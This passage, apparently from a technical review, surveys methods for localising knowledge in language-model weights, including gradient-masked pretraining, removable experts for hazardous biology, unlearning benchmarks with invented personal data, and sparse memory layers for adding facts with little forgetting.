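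In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for it. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

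The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. The paper reports SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6% in some places and 5% in others. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than models trained the ordinary way because they trained for the same number of steps on only the remaining articles.

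The removal was also hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the target text, needed only 13 million. The SGTM model's worse general performance may explain part of its resistance to relearning. When the researchers started from an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, with general knowledge equal to the SGTM model's, it took about as long as the SGTM model to relearn biology.

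Even with the reserved weights in place, the SGTM model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. This result is less prominent, but it matters more to someone who wants to update a concept instead of removing it. Training had to fit nearly all of the labelled biology into fewer than 2% of the weights. When the researchers reserved four times as many neurons and let the biology data also update the embeddings and the MLP layers' outgoing weights, the penalty fell to 30%. After removal, the penalty was 88%, so this looser version also removed less of the biology.

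*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) loosened the mask in another way. It added a small block of MLP neurons to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Batches of virology text always updated the virology block, but updated the shared weights only half the time, chosen at random. On average, this roughly halves the shared weights' learning rate for virology, so this is one of the few tests of a rate between zero and full.

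In a model with 800 million weights, switching blocks on and off gave about the same results as training five separate models on filtered data, and used a fifth of the training compute. A simpler method did about as well when all the text had labels. It trained the shared weights on general text alone, froze them, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. The blocks could be combined freely, but performance generally fell when several adapters were active together.

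### Why unlabelled examples also settle in the reserved weights

Although SGTM lets unlabelled Spanish text change every weight, Spanish mostly doesn't spread through the whole model. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation called absorption, in which labelled examples create useful neurons in the reserved area, and those neurons then help to predict unlabelled text on the same topic. This leaves a smaller error, so the other weights change less.

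Suppose the score for a Spanish word is the sum of one reserved weight and one ordinary weight. Both start at 0, and the correct total is 1. If unlabelled examples train both weights equally from the start, each ends at 0.5, so removing the reserved weight leaves half of the score. If labelled examples have already raised the reserved weight to 0.9, training on unlabelled examples adds only the remaining 0.1, split equally between the two weights. The ordinary weight then ends at 0.05, so removing the reserved weight leaves 5% of the score.

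To look for this effect, Shilov and colleagues took a trained bilingual model, turned off all the masks and measured the gradients from new text, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones, and English text did the opposite. But gradients in the ordinary weights were fairly similar in size for both languages. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after removal, and the researchers suspect that direction matters too. Because they had trained this model with perfect labels, the measurement shows what happens once the separation exists, but not how it forms when labels are missing.

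Comparing SGTM with ordinary training shows how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging because the larger models reserved a smaller share of their MLP neurons, from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The true leakage may be higher, because deleting weights can make some words extremely improbable, which exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. The researchers corrected for this in their main results but not in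 the leakage figures.

Roland and colleagues found a similar benefit in their 800-million-weight model when half of the training data had no labels. After they switched off a subject's block, the model was about as good at that subject as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. With either filtering or adapters, the model matched an ordinary one that was 85% of the way through.

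### Personal data in chosen weights

These experiments removed whole blocks of weights. *LACUNA* instead trains information into known weights to test whether unlearning methods can find them. The researchers continued pretraining two open OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

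When each group was assigned 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the personal data well enough to use. A lack of storage space is unlikely to be the reason, since 2% of the larger model is more than 100 million weights and each group had only 200 people. A small random set of weights may have too little effect on the model's answers when the other weights stay fixed, but the researchers left this question open.

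They then tried to make the models forget the data of three groups and retain the data of the other three. To measure how well each method targeted the right weights, they estimated the probability that a random weight from the target set showed more sign of unlearning than a random weight outside it. A method that changes weights regardless of location scores 0.5. They also tested an "oracle", which was given the location of the target weights and could change only those.

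The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. SimNPO trains the model to give the old answers a low probability, without first locating them in the weights.

| Method | Location score | Accuracy on addresses to forget | Accuracy on details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
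| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

In the larger model, MemFlex did as well as the oracle on both kinds of accuracy, even though its location score was 0.500. SimNPO also removed most of the addresses from the larger model, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 29 points, compared with 1.5 points for the oracle.

To test whether the data was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other invented people, then repeatedly asked for the forgotten email addresses. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex produced many of them, SimNPO's models produced fewer, and the oracle's produced the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

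The oracle's location score was high by design, because the researchers allowed it to change only the right weights. Its good results are more informative, but they don't come from a controlled comparison. The oracle raised the loss on the data to forget and lowered it on the data to keep. MemFlex had a similar objective, but it weighted the two parts differently and made 20 passes through the data instead of the oracle's 200. AlphaEdit and SimNPO used other objectives. A fairer test would run the oracle's objective and settings on all the weights, and again on an equally large set of wrong ones. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison between right and wrong neurons and found no difference in forgetting. But they did not measure how easily the facts came back, and *LACUNA*'s oracle did especially well on that measure for email addresses.

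The chosen weights also had no readable meaning. They were scattered at random, and a classifier trained afterwards to recognise them did barely better than guessing. In early tests, random single weights stored the data about as well as random whole neurons and attention heads. Targeted erasure worked without interpretable neurons because each group's data had weights that no other group's data could change. A developer who uses such weights must keep a record of which ones they are.

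### When strict separation does harm

Restricting text to reserved weights also stops the rest of the model from learning anything useful from it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studied this problem with stories repeated many times in the training data. The goal was for a model to learn from the stories' language without memorising their wording.

They first tried gradient masks, so that repeated stories trained only the reserved neurons and all other stories trained only the rest. The model learned much more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the reserved neurons also hurt its performance on new stories, and the harm increased as training went on, because the reserved neurons stayed active throughout and the other neurons adapted to them. SGTM reduces this problem by switching the reserved weights off on some of the other text.

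In each layer, their own method keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active on all text and puts the other 30% in a pool. Each document has an ID that switches on a fixed part of the pool, usually 30% of it, whenever the document appears. The method uses no gradient mask, but a neuron that is switched off gets no gradient. The shared neurons learn from every document, but training on other documents tends to overwrite the exact wording of any one of them. A document's pool neurons are off most of the time, so they keep what they have memorised.

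Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 100 stories that each appeared 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. Removing the pool from their model raised its loss on those stories to about two thirds that of a model that had never memorised them, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one on new stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

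This works for wording because learning the wording of one story doesn't help the model predict the others. It would probably not isolate a president's name, because thousands of different documents contain the name and would all reinforce it in the shared neurons. The researchers suggest that using topic labels instead of document numbers might isolate broader subjects, but they did not test this.

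### Moving knowledge after pretraining

A mask can control where new learning goes, but it doesn't move what a trained model already knows. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge in three trained mixture-of-experts models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion weights, according to their names. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative groups of neurons, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token.

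The researchers added eight experts to each layer, each a copy of an existing expert that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text. They weakened the originals, then trained on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changed only the new experts and the router. General text changed only the old experts and the router, with the new experts switched off. Extra terms in the loss trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The attention layers and other shared weights stayed frozen.

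Removing the new experts took away only part of the knowledge. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 62.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore applied RMU to the remaining model. They also tested the effect of fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology, before | Hazardous biology, after | MMLU, after |
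|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Same, but with the new experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The last row is the paper's main result. The developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model so that any relearned hazardous knowledge tends to go into them, and removes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the third row is probably a better guide to fine-tuning by outsiders. In that row, the model recovered much of what it had lost.

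The new experts held much of the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Putting them back into the cleaned model, without further training, raised its accuracy on the subject from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, another of the three models, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect. Gradient masks alone did less than the full method, leaving Intern-S2 at 68.4% after removal, compared with 64.3% when the researchers also used the router losses and switched off the new experts on general text.

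The separation was also incomplete. When the researchers removed hazardous biology, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

### Labels and categories

All of these methods except the last need labels while the model is first learning the subject, and the last needs a separate collection of hazardous text. A developer who wants to update the names of office-holders separately would have to plan for it before training and find the text that contains them. Labels that are easy to produce can be inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Absorption makes missing labels less damaging but doesn't remove the need for labels. Document numbers also have to be fairly accurate. Ghosal and colleagues' method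 still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but it worked much less well at 50%.

Most of the experiments also separated only a few broad categories. SGTM handled one category at a time, which was Spanish, biology or, in a further test, military history and warfare. Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 topics in children's stories, and performance on the topics they switched off recovered slightly as the number of topics grew. With their four technical subjects, they tested models of up to 5 billion weights. Finer separation may be possible, because they also describe another 2026 method that isolates many individual facts, though at only one model size. *LACUNA*'s software can store up to 32 masks in one 32-bit number per weight. Masks for every fact in a language model would need far more memory, unless many facts shared each mask.

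Even thorough labelling cannot separate knowledge that two subjects share. If French and Spanish grammar rely on the same weights, confining French to its own weights means the model must either learn some of the shared grammar twice or lack it in one of the languages.

These studies mostly measured how well a model works with a subject removed. None raised the learning rate on a fact's reserved weights to change that fact, then checked whether the model's other knowledge stayed the same. *LACUNA*'s models would suit that experiment well. A researcher could give one group of invented people new email addresses, train only that group's weights at several rates, and count how many of the addresses the model gives for the other groups changed.

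## Do sparse memory layers allow selective updates?

A memory layer contains a very large table of weights, and each token uses only a tiny part of it, so an update can leave almost all of the table unchanged. The layer separates knowledge without labels, whereas a developer who reserves weights for a subject has to label that subject's text before training.

### How a memory layer works

A memory layer replaces one of a language model's MLP layers. Its table has N slots, and each slot has a key and a value, which are both vectors of trainable weights. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, describe the lookup. For a token with activations x, the layer

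1. multiplies x by a matrix to get a query q,
2. takes the dot product of q with every key and keeps the k slots with the highest scores,
3. applies a softmax, which turns those k scores into positive shares s_i that add up to 1, and
4. outputs y = Σ s_i·v_i, where v_i is the value of slot i.

For example, if k = 2 and the two best slots score 2 and 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The output y is 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the second, and the other slots contribute nothing. A learned step then rescales y depending on x.

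Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two halves, taken from two lists. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give about a million combinations, but the layer only compares each half of the query with the 1,024 half-keys in one list. It then combines the best halves, which gives the same result as searching all the full keys.

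A slot is much like an MLP neuron, with the key as its incoming weights and the value as its outgoing weights, but only k slots can be active in one lookup. If a text doesn't use a slot, that slot's value gets no gradient, just as an inactive ReLU neuron's outgoing weights get none, so plain gradient descent leaves the value unchanged.

Memory layers seem especially good at storing facts. Berges and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights and 64 million memory slots. It answered factual questions almost as well as a Llama model with 7 billion weights trained with ten times as much computation.

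### Choosing which slots to train

Some of the slots that French text uses also help with other text, for example by predicting common sentence patterns. Training them could damage other abilities. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore train only the slots that a batch uses unusually often. They rank slots by TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document but rare in others:

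score(i) = [c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] · log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch uses slot i, B is the number of batches in a sample of background text, and b(i) is the number of those background batches that use slot i at least once. The researchers used 1,000 batches of general web text as the background. The table shows the scores of three hypothetical slots.

| Slot | Share of this batch's lookups | Background batches that use it | Score |
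|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 1% | 300 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.5% | 4 | 0.026 |

Slot C ranks first, although the batch uses slot A four times as often. The method trains the values of the top t slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. The other slots still contribute to the output.

In the proposal's terms, this sets k = 1 for the chosen slots and k = 0 for all other weights, and chooses the slots again for every batch. The developer doesn't have to name a concept or find its weights, because the batch determines the selection. But each batch should then be about only one thing, because 64 different facts in one batch would all compete for the same t slots.

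Freezing the rest of the model also keeps each slot responding to the same inputs. Lin and colleagues' model has only one memory layer, so fine-tuning changes nothing that affects that layer's queries or keys, and a given text uses the same slots before and after. An ordinary neuron, by contrast, can start responding to different things when earlier layers change.

### Learning 1,000 facts

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion weights and a memory of one million slots. The model makes four lookups of 32 slots each for every token, so each token uses at most 128 slots. They taught the model 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA question set, one at a time. Each batch contained 64 rewordings of one fact, and they trained the top 500 slots.

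They compared this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds matrices that affect how the model processes every input. Instead of training all 4.2 million weights in a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, LoRA at rank 32 trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 weights in total and adds their product to the original.

The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions used to measure forgetting, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning also learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The drops are percentages of low starting scores, about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ordinary model and somewhat higher for the model with memory.

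The memory layer does not prevent forgetting by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the model with memory, its loss on school mathematics problems rose to 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for an ordinary model that had barely changed. Training the values of every slot that a batch used caused much less forgetting, but still more than training only the top t slots, with no clear gain in learning.

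Ranking slots only by how often the batch used them, without comparing against background text, gave similar learning but more forgetting at t = 500, and less learning and more forgetting at t = 50. Using the TriviaQA questions themselves as background also led to significantly more forgetting, because the ranking no longer avoided slots used for other subjects. A developer therefore has to choose background text that represents what the model should keep.

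The researchers also varied t from 25 to 1,000 and tried learning rates of 0.1 and 2. Updating more slots or using a higher rate generally increased both learning and forgetting, but past some point, further increases made both worse. The usual tradeoff therefore still applies to the selected slots, but across the settings they tried, sparse memory fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better than full fine-tuning or LoRA.

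In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with t = 10,000. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better than on single facts, probably because the training text was more varied. Sparse memory fine-tuning matched their scores on questions about the passages and again caused much less forgetting.

### How many slots does a fact use?

For each fact, Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model used for every rewording and for the question, and typically found between 100 and 500. The table gives three examples, with the smallest number of trained slots that let the model answer correctly.

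| Question | Shared slots | Trained slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| How long a swimmer's ban lasted | 477 | 25 |
| The name of a cat in a television comedy | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

Some of the shared slots are probably not specific to the fact, because a slot that responds to almost any English sentence would also be shared by every rewording. The slots that TF-IDF selected often became active near the beginning or end of a name, which suggests that many of them relate to particular people and things.

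The slots are therefore selective, but there isn't one slot per fact. The paper does not report how many facts share a slot, which a developer would need to know to call a slot monosemantic.

Although training needs only 25 slots to add a fact, the fact doesn't necessarily occupy 25 slots. Training can make an answer more likely through any slot that the question uses, just as it can suppress an answer through neurons that never stored it. This is enough to add a fact, but to erase one, a developer would have to change every slot that contributes to the answer, and possibly the model's other layers.

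### Plain gradient descent and AdamW

Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for all three methods, and sparse memory fine-tuning caused the least forgetting. Switching it to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further. They suggest that AdamW's adaptive step sizes, momentum and weight decay can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways, but did not test each separately.

Momentum could easily cause such a problem, because it keeps moving weights after their gradients become zero. Suppose only one batch in a long run trains a particular slot. Plain gradient descent changes the slot's value only during that batch. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam moves each weight in the value by about 3η during that batch and by another 29η over the following batches, which are about other facts.

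Plain gradient descent did not help the other methods in the same way. The table shows their scores at four learning rates.

| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning, new facts | Full fine-tuning, other questions | LoRA (rank 128), new facts | LoRA (rank 128), other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
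| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

No single learning rate for the whole model worked well for both learning new facts and retaining old knowledge. Sparse memory fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The other two methods could also score above 0.7 with AdamW, but they then caused much more forgetting.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Most models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues at the University of Michigan replaced three MLP layers with memory layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights. They trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching the model new facts. The model learned quickly and forgot less than with full fine-tuning.

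A second way of choosing slots is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Slot i's score is p(i)·log[p(i)/r(i)], where p(i) is its share of the batch's lookups and r(i) is its share of background use. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model trained on TriviaQA, but the KL rule did better on another set of factual questions, so neither was better overall.

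The same group then ran a larger comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), training the model on 60,000 medical exam questions. Replacing MLP layers did lasting damage, so their better versions kept the original layers and added a memory alongside three of them. The table shows two of these versions.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
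|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, KL rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With the KL rule, the model kept almost all of its old knowledge but gained only 2.5 points on the exam, about half as much as with LoRA or full fine-tuning. With TF-IDF, it learned almost nothing.

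This is weaker evidence for sparse updates than the 1.3-billion-weight experiment. Gupta and colleagues report LoRA results at only one learning rate, so LoRA with a lower learning rate might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues tried many settings for each method, so this objection applies less to their comparison.

The small gain on the exam is not strong evidence against the method either, because the conditions were very different from those in the experiment with 1,000 facts. Each memory had only 16,384 slots, and every step trained 512 of them. The average slot received about 350 updates over the whole run, compared with about half an update in the 1,000-fact experiment. Gupta and colleagues also used AdamW and trained their memory much less beforehand, which left less time for its contents to become organised.

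### Memories that look up phrases

In another kind of memory, the words themselves determine which slots a token uses. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, which stores vectors for n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in a table. A fixed formula converts the latest two or three tokens into row addresses, so a developer can find the rows for a phrase without running the model. But as in an embedding table, the rows depend on spelling, so "the French president" and "France's head of state" use different rows.

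In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such updates in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights. They compared several methods of teaching it 2,000 false facts in batches. One method fine-tuned only the rows active at the last token of the subject's name, which is equivalent to setting the learning rate to zero for all other weights.

| Method | Success on edited prompts | Success on new wordings | Success on unrelated questions |
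|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning only the subject's rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Training only the subject's rows protected unrelated answers very well, but the model often didn't give the new fact when the question was reworded. On a second set of questions, this method succeeded on only 67% of the edited prompts themselves.

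EngramEdit does better by having the model write several versions of each prompt and finding the rows that each version uses. It works out what the memory should output for the new answer, then solves for all the row changes together. As in AlphaEdit, the last step has an exact solution and needs no learning rate. EngramEdit also penalises changes to rows that ordinary text uses often, which is somewhat like giving those rows a lower local learning rate. Surprisingly, removing the penalty lowered the average of the three scores only from 93.9 to 93.4, while solving for each version of a prompt separately lowered it to 77.4.

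In Li's *User as Engram* (2026), which tested models with up to 1.2 billion weights, writing a fact into its rows left the activations at every other position in the test sentence exactly the same, while a LoRA trained on the same fact changed them everywhere. But Li's model could not combine stored facts. For example, it could give the name of a user's doctor but not the doctor's workplace unless that answer was also stored. Cai and colleagues got better results when the model reasoned step by step, because each intermediate answer could activate the next phrase's rows.

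### Skills, larger models and long sequences

Most of this evidence concerns facts, and skills may be harder to update this way. When Berges and colleagues replaced more than about three MLP layers with memory layers, the model got worse, which suggests that MLP layers do something memory layers cannot. Sparse memory fine-tuning freezes the remaining MLP layers, along with the attention layers that many skills depend on. Lin and colleagues propose testing the method on coding and reasoning next.

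Evidence from larger models comes mostly from phrase memories. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added a phrase memory to Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights and trained the memory on news or medical questions. The models kept between 99.4% and 100.1% of their average performance on other tasks. But in the two cases they examined most closely, more than a quarter of the tokens in unrelated text also matched phrases in the memory. The choice of rows was therefore not selective enough by itself, and a learned gate kept the effect of these matches small.

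Long sequences of updates are another problem, because each update can damage the ones before it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. They used LoRA and did not test memory layers. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each fact's training text had repeated the same statement, and 46% if the text had been varied. The difference came from the training text for the later facts, not the text for the fact being tested.

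Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, tested a memory over successive updates in a model that finds documents by generating their identifiers. They fine-tuned the model on each new batch of documents, then froze it and trained only selected memory slots, excluding those that earlier batches had used most. This substantially improved retrieval of the older documents. But the memory was repairing damage from ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how long a model could learn through its memory alone.

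Cai and colleagues stored as many as 5,000 facts in a model, which then kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. In a smaller model, Li found that facts interfered with each other when many were stored at once. With 1,000 facts, the model's top answer was right only about a third of the time, compared with at least 98% when each fact had its own memory rows.

A memory layer with a million slots may eventually have the same problem. If each fact trained 500 slots at random, about 39% of the first fact's slots would change again by the time the model had learned 1,000 facts, and over 99% by 10,000. With 25 slots per fact, these figures would be about 2% and 22%. Related facts would probably share slots more often, because similar text tends to use the same ones.
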